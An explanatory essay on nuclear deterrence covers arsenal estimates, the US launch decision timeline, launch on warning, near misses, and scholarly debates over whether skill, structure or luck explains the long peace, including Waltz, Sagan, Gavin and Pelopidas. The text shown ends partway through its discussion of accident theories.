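# Nuclear deterrence as a precedent: skill, luck and automated lethal decisions

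## What nuclear deterrence is and what has to be explained

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would make the attack not worthwhile. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. In the 81 years since, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war, and no two great powers have fought a full-scale war with each other. Historians call this absence of great-power war the long peace.

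Scholars and officials disagree about the reason. Some credit deterrence and the care of the people who run it, some credit luck, and some think the bomb made little difference. A fourth group thinks deterrence works only because it carries a real risk of disaster. Much of the disagreement depends on practical matters, such as which weapons would survive an attack and how many minutes a president has to decide.

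### Deterrence between two states

Suppose two hostile states, A and B, each have 100 missiles and 20 large cities. A's missiles all stand in the open at known sites, and B could destroy them in one surprise attack. A can threaten to retaliate, but after that attack it would have nothing to retaliate with, so the threat gives B little reason to hold back. A's leaders know this, so in a bad crisis they would feel pressure to fire before they lost their missiles. B's leaders would see that and feel pressure to fire even earlier.

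Now A puts 20 of its missiles on submarines that B cannot find. B can still destroy the other 80, but the 20 at sea are enough for one missile per city. A has gained a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. If B builds submarines as well, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and it can arise without either state agreeing to it or wanting it.

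Let G be what B would gain from a successful attack, L what it would lose to retaliation, and p B's estimate of the chance of retaliation. B's expected loss from attacking exceeds its gain when p × L is greater than G. If L is a thousand times G, this happens when p is just above one in a thousand, which is why a few surviving submarines can matter more than hundreds of vulnerable missiles.

The sum describes a deliberate choice. It assumes that B's leaders have a rough idea of p and L and weigh them, and that their forces fire only on their orders. It leaves out inadvertent war, a nuclear war that neither side's leaders set out to start and that begins through error, misreading or loss of control.

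Real states also try to deter more than the example covers. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, describes a US arsenal meant to deter both nuclear and non-nuclear aggression against the United States and its allies. This is harder, because a threat to start a nuclear war for an ally's sake is less believable than a threat to avenge one's own cities. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, notes that the United States has never adopted a "no first use" policy.

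### Who has the weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, while the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

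The breakdown by country comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, who have since updated the figures for 2026.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | about 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | up to 34 | 620 | 620 |
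| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | a few at most | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

These are estimates, and rough ones for several countries, because most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. The two counts agree, but the same small group of analysts produces both, so neither is an independent check on the other.

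The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, and most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025. China is expanding its arsenal fastest, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), but even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

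No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). On-site inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented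 summit* (2026).

### From a sensor alert to a launch order

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid the use of nuclear weapons. More is publicly known about the American system than about most others. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Bruce Blair, 2019) describes minute by minute what would happen after a Russian missile launch.

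| Step | Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | An infrared satellite picks up the hot plume of the rising missile |
| Assessment | by 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high |
| Conference | 4 to 10 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and dial in advisers; a commander sets out the response options |
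| Decision | 10 to 17 | The president deliberates while ground radars look for the missiles in mid-flight |
| Transmission | 17 to 20 | The president picks an option and proves their identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the order |
| Launch | 20 to 27 | Crews check the order, unlock their missiles and fire them from their silos |

The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

Software already does part of the detection. Early-warning systems use rule-based programs to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). The system also requires warning from independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. In Blair's timeline, however, the radars detect nothing before minute 10, so the call to the president can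 go out on satellite evidence alone.

The president makes the decision, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule it. Senior advisers may join the call, but Blair writes that they only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair's timeline leaves the president about seven minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten, and Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows two or three at best. All of these estimates assume a missile flight time of about 30 minutes but differ on how much of it the other steps take. A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time, when the president in Blair's timeline would still be deliberating.

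The procedure runs this fast to preserve the option of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. (Lewis calls this "launch under attack", a term some other writers reserve for a launch after the first detonations.) The option matters most for missiles in silos, because an enemy knows where they are. Lewis gives launch times of about two minutes for a silo missile and about twelve for a submarine's missiles. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin to fire only at minute 35 or later, when Russian warheads are already landing.

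Specialists have argued over this option for decades. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it strengthened deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, argued against it in the press, according to a history by the National Security Archive (2019). The same history describes Blair, a former missile launch officer, as the most persistent critic of keeping missiles on high alert, so the timeline above comes from a party to the dispute. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War and argue that a president who had launched before the supposed attack arrived would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that a president does not have to launch, since enough American weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, a point the Council on Foreign Relations also reports.

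Chambers and colleagues recommend keeping the option to fire quickly even if the weapons would survive an attack. They argue that visible readiness to do so complicates an enemy's plans. They also worry that after an attack on the country's leaders and communications, intact submarines might wait for an order that nobody could send. The case for speed therefore depends a good deal on how well the command system would survive, and they recommend strengthening that system so that a president faces less pressure to hurry.

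### Always and never

Launch on warning is one answer to a problem every nuclear state has. The state's weapons must always work when its leaders order their use, or the threat behind deterrence is empty, but they must never go off or leave their launchers without that order. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a paper on modernising the American system, calls this pair of demands the "always/never rule".

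Several safeguards protect the "never" side. Under the two-person rule, two authorised operators must both confirm and act before anything happens. Electronic locks called permissive action links keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. On the "always" side, the military sends a launch order over several radio systems at once and keeps aircraft with long trailing antennas to reach submerged submarines.

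A measure that serves one demand can hurt the other. If a weapon will fire only on a code from the president, an enemy who kills the president and cuts communications may have disabled the weapon. Giving officers the codes in advance would solve that problem, but it would let more people start a war by mistake. Britain's solution is for the prime minister to write each missile submarine's captain a letter with instructions in case all communications are lost.

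China, India and Pakistan have traditionally leaned towards "never" by storing most of their warheads apart from their missiles. This makes an accidental launch very unlikely, but stored warheads take time to prepare and an enemy might destroy them first. China may be moving away from this practice. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces, and note that it is developing an early-warning system. They see both as part of an effort to strengthen its second-strike capability. These changes would also expose China to some of the risks of high alert that Russia and the United States have faced for decades.

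Some measures serve both demands. Chambers and colleagues cite warheads designed to prevent a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire. Submarines also help, because leaders whose weapons can survive an attack can wait for better information. However, submarines are hard to reach by radio in wartime.

### How to judge a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use or an unintended nuclear detonation and did not. The label covers very different things, from a computer fault that a duty officer clears up in minutes to a bomber that crashes with its weapons aboard. Three questions help to sort them:

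- What failed?
- What stopped it?
- Which barriers still stood before a launch or a detonation?

In one hypothetical case, a faulty computer at a warning centre shows 200 incoming missiles. The officers on duty ring the radar stations, whose radars show nothing, and they close the matter before anyone wakes the president. A routine cross-check has caught the error, and the conference, the president's judgement and the crews' authentication of the order remain as further safeguards. In a second case, the computer fails in the same way while the radars are out of service, and one officer dismisses the alarm on a hunch. The outcome is the same, but a different officer might have passed the alarm on.

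The third question needs care because barriers are not always independent. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If the same false information misleads the officers, the commander and the president, the chance that all three fail could be close to one in ten. Anyone who only counts the remaining barriers may therefore badly underestimate the danger. People can also overestimate it by treating a frightening alarm as a narrow escape when several sound barriers remained.

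### Structure, skill and luck

The two facts in the record may have different explanations. Great powers might have avoided war with each other for reasons unrelated to the bomb, and the threat of retaliation does not by itself explain why nuclear states have held back against opponents without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation.

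Each fact could have three sources. One is the structure of the situation, meaning features that would have restrained almost any leaders, such as the enormous destruction a nuclear war would cause and submarines that nobody can find. Another is skill, which covers deliberate choices, safety design and crisis management. The rest is luck, which in this debate means whatever came about independently of attempts at control, in spite of them or because they failed.

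Suppose a woman has driven the same mountain road to work for forty winters without a crash. The road has a guard rail and little traffic, so most people would be fairly safe on it. She also fits winter tyres and slows down before the bends. One January morning she still slid across the centre line on the ice, but no lorry was coming. Her record is due partly to the road, partly to her driving and partly to the lane being empty that morning. It makes little sense to ask exactly what percentage each contributed, since the guard rail might not have saved a careless driver and good tyres would not have stopped a lorry.

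The categories also overlap. Somebody decided to put up that guard rail, just as governments decided to build missile submarines, so one generation's skill can become part of the next generation's structure. Forty winters without a crash would look the same from outside whether she had skidded once or thirty times, so we would have to ask about the mornings when she skidded to find out how much she owed to the empty lane.

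## The case that deterrence has kept the peace

People who credit deterrence with the long peace rely on an idea almost as old as nuclear weapons. They argue that a government that expects nuclear retaliation stands to lose far more from a major war than it could gain by winning, so it avoids fighting another nuclear power.

A month after Hiroshima, the University of Chicago invited 46 scientists, economists and officials to a conference on controlling atomic energy. One of them, the economist Jacob Viner, expected the American monopoly on the bomb to end. He argued that two states with the bomb could then retaliate against each other in kind, which made the weapon "a war deterrent, a peace-making force". A 1983 Princeton lecture, later printed in The New York Review of Books, credits Viner with the first use of the word "deterrent" in this context. In a talk that November, *The Implications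 of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (Viner, reprinted 2024), he looked to great-power diplomacy and the United Nations, as well as the bomb, to keep the peace.

Bernard Brodie, a naval historian and former student of Viner's, developed the idea more fully. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and then lost its own would suffer far more than defeated Germany had, even if it won the war. A good chance of retaliation, or a belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. The military had existed mainly to win wars, Brodie wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

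Brodie made this conditional on the United States first making sure that it could still retaliate after an attack. He also thought that irresponsible or desperate men might again come to rule powerful states, and he hoped only to convince their generals that aggression would bring substantial losses. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) quotes his further caveat that the bomb might deter a direct attack on a great power without preventing the political crises from which wars usually develop.

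### Why a small chance of retaliation can be enough

The simple sum used earlier set the attacker's gain G against p × L, the chance of retaliation times the loss it would bring. It let the attacker keep the gain even after retaliation. If retaliation wipes out the gain as well, the attack is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. That is more than zero only if

p < G / (G + L).

If L equals G, an attacker can expect a net gain whenever the chance of retaliation is below 50 per cent. The threshold falls to about 9 per cent if L is ten times G, and to about 0.1 per cent if L is 1,000 times G, which is almost the same answer as the simple sum gives.

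The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) built his case on that low threshold in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He argued that leaders who start a conventional war do not know whether they will win but can expect only limited damage if they lose, whereas leaders who start a nuclear war do not know whether their country will survive. A conventional attack can therefore make sense when success is probable, but a nuclear attack makes sense only when success is assured.

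This also gave Waltz an answer to an old puzzle about deterrence. Once an attack has happened, retaliation gains the victim nothing and may bring further destruction, so a rational victim might not retaliate. Waltz replied that an attacker who counted on this would be risking its own cities. The attacker's uncertainty is therefore enough to deter it, even if the victim cannot prove that it would retaliate.

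On this view even small arsenals can deter. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee 100 per cent. Later a pseudonymous analyst doubted that China could deter the Soviet Union with 120 to 160 unreliable missiles and 80 obsolete bombers. Waltz thought Soviet leaders would instead ask what aim was worth the possible loss of Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps of Moscow. Brodie had been less sure that the weak could deter the strong. In a footnote to the draft of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), he pointed out that a great power could answer a small state's nuclear threat with a threat of its own.

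### Where the assumptions are weakest

Like the simpler sum, the inequality assumes informed, calculating leaders in full control of their forces. Waltz argued that their information need not be good, because nobody who expects to lose between two and ten cities will care about the exact number. This is a strong point about L, but p is harder to know because it depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and whether anyone could still order their use. False warnings raise a different problem, because the inequality describes a decision to start a war, and a president who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air thinks the war has begun.

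The inequality also treats holding back as free of risk. In a crisis, leaders may fear that the enemy is about to strike first. Let q be the chance, in their eyes, that they will suffer the loss L even if they hold back, and assume that a successful first strike would remove this danger. Attacking then looks better than waiting when

p < (G + q × L) / (G + L).

If L is again 1,000 times G, a q of 10 per cent raises the threshold from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent, and a q of 50 per cent raises it to about 50 per cent. A force with a 1 per cent chance of retaliating could therefore deter a calm opponent but not a frightened one.

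Waltz discussed a scenario by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in which Soviet leaders strike first to save a collapsing regime. He thought it silly to suppose that a revolt at home would lead them to do this, but he accepted that they might if they believed an American attack was coming. He argued that other states would see the danger and avoid making a nuclear power desperate. Nobody could demand the unconditional surrender of such a state, for instance. In his account, peace depends more on leaders' aversion to catastrophe than on their rationality, but it also requires restraint from their opponents.

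### Do states or organisations hold the weapons?

The best-known objection was to the assumption that a state acts as one person. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz and Sagan), a book-length debate named after Waltz's 1981 paper, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. His reason was that the large organisations that look after the weapons, most of them military, have their own routines, biases and interests.

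Waltz set three requirements for a deterrent force. Part of it must seem able to survive an attack, it must not have to fire early in response to what may be a false alarm, and it must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use. Every state has good reason to want such a force, but the people in charge of the weapons may not deliver it. According to *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review essay on recent books about nuclear strategy, the "nuclear pessimists" of the 1990s feared that officers might press for preventive war or fail to build forces that could survive an attack, and that complex weapons systems might produce accidents. According to the essay, Sagan is convincing on the risk of accidents.

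Waltz had anticipated much of this in 1981. He thought soldiers might well be more cautious than civilians, since they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. New nuclear states would have small arsenals, which are easier to control, and good reason to look after them, because a stray warhead could bring retaliation. The older nuclear states had also managed their first crude weapons when relations between them were at their worst.

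Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, also rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of a later edition of the debate, he expected a few well-chosen warheads to bring rapid de-escalation. No two nuclear states have exchanged nuclear strikes, so there is no evidence for or against this prediction.

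Most of Waltz's replies are about motive, while Sagan's objection is about competence. An air force can want to avoid an accident and still have one. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. This asymmetry is a good reason to worry about the future, but it does less to explain the past, since deterrence could have stopped deliberate wars even while the organisations running it made serious mistakes.

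### The nuclear revolution and the long peace

In the later Cold War, several scholars extended Brodie's insight into what they called the theory of the nuclear revolution. Robert Jervis, one of the most influential, set it out in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. It starts from the claim that if two states both have second-strike capability, neither can win a war against the other. The side that is ahead on the battlefield keeps its lead only as long as the other side holds back its nuclear weapons.

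The theory's supporters concluded that if victory is impossible, a bigger arsenal does not help, and allies and strategic territory matter less. They also expected crises to become rare, because the side defending what it already has usually cares more about the outcome and will hold out longer. Jervis noted that defenders had this advantage before 1945 too, but argued that mutual vulnerability magnified it.

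The theory's implications for smaller wars are less clear. The strategist Glenn Snyder reasoned that two states confident of avoiding all-out nuclear war might feel freer to fight below that level, an idea now known as the stability-instability paradox. Jervis disagreed, arguing that leaders know fighting can escalate even if neither side wants it to.

The 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan gives each of them some support. It broke out a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, and a widely used dataset lists it as the only war between two nuclear-armed states. India decided early not to widen the fighting, and *Just Like Yesterday?* judges that fear of nuclear use probably played a part in that decision. The essay attributes Pakistan's withdrawal mainly to diplomatic isolation and Indian success on the ground. Nuclear weapons may therefore have helped limit the war, though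 they did not prevent it.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis popularised the term "long peace" in the 1980s to describe stability between the great powers. E-International Relations quotes him asking whether it was "stretching things a bit" to use the word "peace" for decades of devastating limited wars. He attributed the stability partly to nuclear weapons, but also to the division of power between two superpowers, to satellites that let each side see the other's missiles, and to unwritten rules such as respecting each other's spheres of influence.

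Waltz likewise named two causes, nuclear weapons and a world with only two great powers. That two-power world ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the great powers have still not fought each other. So bipolarity cannot be essential to the long peace, although this does not prove that nuclear weapons are.

### Careful by structure or by practice

Defenders of deterrence often conflate two claims that lead to different expectations. One is that the prospect of destruction makes leaders careful, whoever they are. The other is that people learned over time to manage a dangerous situation.

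| | If structure makes leaders careful | If people learned to manage the danger |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear states | Cautious from the start | At most risk in their early years |
| Reckless leaders | Restrained when their own survival is at stake | Able to discard safeguards and raise the risk |
| Loss of treaties and direct contacts | Little effect on the chance of war | A growing danger |

Waltz held the structural view. He cited Uganda's Idi Amin and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi as supposedly irrational rulers who became restrained when somebody threatened their hold on power. Neither had nuclear weapons, so these cases show only that such rulers respond to threats. Waltz also believed that nuclear weapons would have stopped Hitler in the 1930s. He was less certain about Hitler in 1945, who had little left to lose, and his argument for that case relied on the generals disobeying.

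Mao's China is a better test. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin calls it far more of a "rogue" state than Iraq, Iran or North Korea. It had fought American troops in Korea and attacked India, and Mao talked about prevailing in a nuclear war. After its first nuclear test in 1964, China built few weapons, remained deterred and before long became a de facto American ally. Chinese and Soviet troops did fight on their border in 1969, but the clashes did not grow into a war.

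The argument that the superpowers learned from experience begins with what they did after the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In 1963 they set up the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow, because messages during the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. President Kennedy had already ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 banned mock attacks on each other's ships and set up regular meetings between the two navies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s dealt with the weapons themselves.

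A norm against using nuclear weapons also developed in these years, and some strategists tried to resist it. In 1957 Henry Kissinger wanted to break down the "atmosphere of special horror" around nuclear weapons so that the United States could fight limited nuclear wars, but he dropped the idea in 1961. A NATO exercise in 1955 had estimated that 268 bombs on German soil would kill at least 1.5 million people in under three days.

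The norm could help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and why the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, against opponents who could not retaliate with their own. Both countries may also have held back for other reasons. Waltz thought no attacker could be sure how the other nuclear powers would react. Nuclear use might also have ruined the disputed territory or pushed more countries to build the bomb.

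The timing of the crises only partly fits the learning view. The worst superpower crises came between 1958 and 1962, before most of these measures existed, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil a year after their 1998 nuclear tests. But tension between the superpowers rose again in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after the hotline, the locks and the first treaties were in place.

Gavin even doubts that SALT helped. He cites evidence that it angered the Soviet military, which may have contributed to the deployment of new SS-20 missiles, and that it worried America's European allies. He suggests the talks may have undermined the détente they were meant to support, though he presents this as a question for archival research. Locks and hotlines are easier to defend, because they reduce particular dangers whatever the two governments think of each other.

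### Why secure states keep competing

The main recent challenge to the theory of the nuclear revolution comes from Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who ask, "If nuclear-armed countries are fundamentally secure from attack, why don't they act accordingly?" (quoted in Providence, 2020). During the Cold War, the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads and competed for allies all over the world. Today, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals, and the world's usable stockpiles are growing again.

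*Just Like Yesterday?* reviews four books that take up this puzzle, by Lieber and Press, Brendan Green, Mark Bell, and Gavin himself. All of them think that states have sound reasons to compete. Four of the reasons bear directly on the case for deterrence:

- **Survivability changes.** More accurate missiles, better sensors and faster data processing can expose weapons that were once safe. A state that relaxes may lose its second-strike capability.
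- **Small arsenals can attract an attack.** Lieber and Press argue that a vulnerable force may deter in peacetime but becomes a prime target once a war has started. This is the effect of a rising q in the inequality above.
- **Both sides may think they are the defender.** In the Berlin crisis the Soviet Union was trying to change the city's status, but Gavin argues that it did so largely to stop West Germany from getting nuclear weapons.
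- **Nuclear weapons serve other aims.** A large arsenal reassures allies. It can also shield a state that attacks somebody else, and some analysts see Russia's invasion of Ukraine in this light.

The theory also has trouble explaining American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*, in War on the Rocks, points out that if these weapons make their owners secure and cautious, Washington should have been relaxed about new nuclear states, but it spent decades trying to prevent them. Gavin argues that American leaders understood deterrence very well and did not want other countries to use it against them. Even a weak state with a few bombs could limit what the United States was free to do.

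All the critics concede that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely between the countries that own them. The review essay finds this hard to reconcile with their other claims, because if the theory is wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, its success on war might have some other cause. It answers that competition makes leaders more afraid of losing control in a confrontation, which restrains them. It adds that Britain and France have behaved much as the theory predicts, while the United States has been unusually ambitious.

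D'Ambruoso (2023) also defends the basic claim in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, using Ukraine and Korea as cases. Critics have seriously weakened the idea that nuclear weapons end competition between states. Their evidence counts much less against the narrower claim that nuclear states avoid large wars with one another, which is the claim that matters for the long peace.

### Has the danger been exaggerated?

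Gavin's view that policymakers and strategists have long exaggerated nuclear danger also helps the defenders of deterrence. As early as 1947, many people considered a third world war with nuclear weapons all but inevitable. Experts later expected dozens of smaller and less responsible states to get the bomb, and after that some leading specialists thought a terrorist nuclear explosion on American soil was nearly certain. None of this happened. He also argues that one or two crude bombs, however horrific, could never compare with the full-scale exchange between superpowers that seemed possible around 1960.

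Gavin wrote this around 2014, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the current growth in arsenals. The failed forecasts are good evidence against people who were nearly certain of disaster, but a danger can be serious without being nearly certain. Alarm may also have helped prevent the predicted disasters, because frightened governments negotiated treaties and put locks on their weapons. He admits this is hard to prove or disprove.

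He does not conclude that the advocates of deterrence are right, either. The Soviet Union was in ruins and the United States did not want territory, so the two might not have fought even if nobody had invented the bomb, and conquest has become less profitable for reasons largely unrelated to nuclear weapons. He doubts that the Berlin and Cuban crises would have happened without nuclear weapons. He adds that declassified documents show that Cold War crises were often far more unstable than scholars had thought, and that both superpowers had terrifying accidents and false alarms.

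## The case that the world has been lucky

Several officials who helped run the American and Soviet nuclear forces later said luck had kept the world out of nuclear war. Most of them were referring to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. They did not all mean the same thing by luck, and some were in a better position to judge than others.

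During the Cuban missile crisis, former secretary of state Dean Acheson advised President Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, but Kennedy rejected his advice and chose a naval blockade. In a 1969 article for Esquire, Acheson put the peaceful outcome down to "dumb luck", by which he meant that Khrushchev's confusion and loss of nerve had rescued Kennedy from a poor choice. He was judging the two leaders, and his claim had little to do with accidents.

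Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense in 1962, knew far more about the American side. "We lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides," he said, in a remark quoted in Hatfield's *Luck in war*. He learned some of what alarmed him only at a conference in Havana in 1992, where he heard that the Soviet force in Cuba had been four times as large as the Pentagon believed and had tactical nuclear weapons. He told the conference that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war with 99 per cent probability. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, objects that nobody could know the odds so precisely. The figure also applies only to an invasion, which Kennedy never ordered.

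Katzenstein reports that Nikolai Leonov, the KGB's head of Cuban affairs, also credited luck, so the view was not confined to Americans. General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s, said after he retired that the world had escaped a nuclear holocaust through some mixture of skill, luck and divine intervention, and he suspected that divine intervention was the largest part. William Perry analysed intelligence on the Cuban missiles in 1962 and became secretary of defense in 1994. In his 2015 memoir, he gave good luck as much credit as good management.

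Donald Rumsfeld, another former secretary of defense, said the Cold War was won by the resolve of free nations, not by fate or luck. He and McNamara could both be right, because Rumsfeld was explaining why the West won and McNamara was explaining why the two sides did not destroy each other.

### What counts as nuclear luck

The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas has tried to turn such remarks into a usable concept. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, offers what he presents as the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck. It is the three-part definition introduced earlier, and the historical record has examples of each part:

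- **Independently of control:** In 1968 a burning American bomber with four hydrogen bombs aboard flew over the Thule airbase in Greenland after its crew had bailed out, and crashed seven miles beyond it.
- **In spite of control:** In 1962 an alarm system meant to protect nuclear-armed aircraft wrongly told pilots in Wisconsin that war had begun, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them taking off.
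- **Because control failed:** In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting what turned out to be a false missile warning.

Pelopidas complains that policymakers and military leaders have long acknowledged luck while scholars have failed to account for it. A scholar may grant that the world was lucky in 1962 and still explain the outcome entirely by signals, threats and good management. Katzenstein cites Pelopidas's word count of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a founding text of deterrence theory by the economist Thomas Schelling. "Risk" appears 102 times, "chance" 75 times, "uncertainty" 10 times and "luck" once. A word count is thin evidence, and Katzenstein thinks Schelling understood uncertainty well. Katzenstein mainly criticizes later scholars, who kept the part of Schelling's theory that they could calculate and dropped the rest.

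This habit matters because people who think they managed a danger will be more willing to face it again. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) attributes overconfidence about nuclear crises to failures to learn from earlier ones. Using unpublished French documents, he found that some sources of this overconfidence were particularly acute in France. He also argues that scholarship has a survivor's bias, because historians can study only the crises that left people alive to write about them.

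Industry has the same problem. *The fair reward problem* (2019), a paper on how people mistake luck for merit, warns that if nobody is penalized for a severe near miss that ended well by luck, overconfidence grows and risk management decays. Newer nuclear states may be more prone to overconfidence. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) points out that many of their leaders head personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion do less to check a leader's biases, among which she lists overconfidence.

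### Two theories of accidents

A separate argument for luck comes from the study of organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident, even if everyone does their job properly. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

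Charles Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. He distinguished them from disasters caused by serious mismanagement, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes in a survey of this literature.

Other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, including two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and several nuclear power stations. Their conclusions became known as high reliability theory. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions they thought necessary: leaders who put safety first, backup systems that are independent of each other, constant staff training, a strong safety culture, and learning from near misses.

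The two schools also disagree about whether an organisation can combine central control with freedom for its operators. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, but a tightly coupled system needs central control because a local improvisation can have distant effects. Perrow thought an organisation had to trade one against the other. High reliability theorists think it can have both if training and culture give operators the same goals as headquarters, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). The trade-off is especially awkward with nuclear weapons, because an officer with enough freedom to stop a mistaken launch might also have enough to start one.

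### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in the debate over the spread of nuclear weapons, tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993). He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had generous funding, strict discipline and intensively trained crews, and its commanders had strong reasons to avoid accidents. If dangerous failures were common even there, there were limits to how well funding, discipline and training could prevent them.

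Sagan used declassified documents to examine weapons safety and warning systems during the Cuban crisis, the Thule crash, and the military's record of learning from its mistakes. He found many near-accidents that nobody had made public. On 28 October 1962, for example, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Tampa, Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while somebody was running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba. Another facility would normally have told the operators that the satellite was coming, but commanders had moved that facility to missile-warning work. Each step was harmless or even sensible by itself, which is the pattern Perrow described.

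In a conference abstract, also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan names three causes of such failures. Complexity means that backup devices often share hidden weaknesses, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and the interests of the people involved get in the way of learning. An officer who reports a near-accident may damage a career or a unit's reputation. Petrov's superiors, for instance, reprimanded him for a mistake in his logbook.

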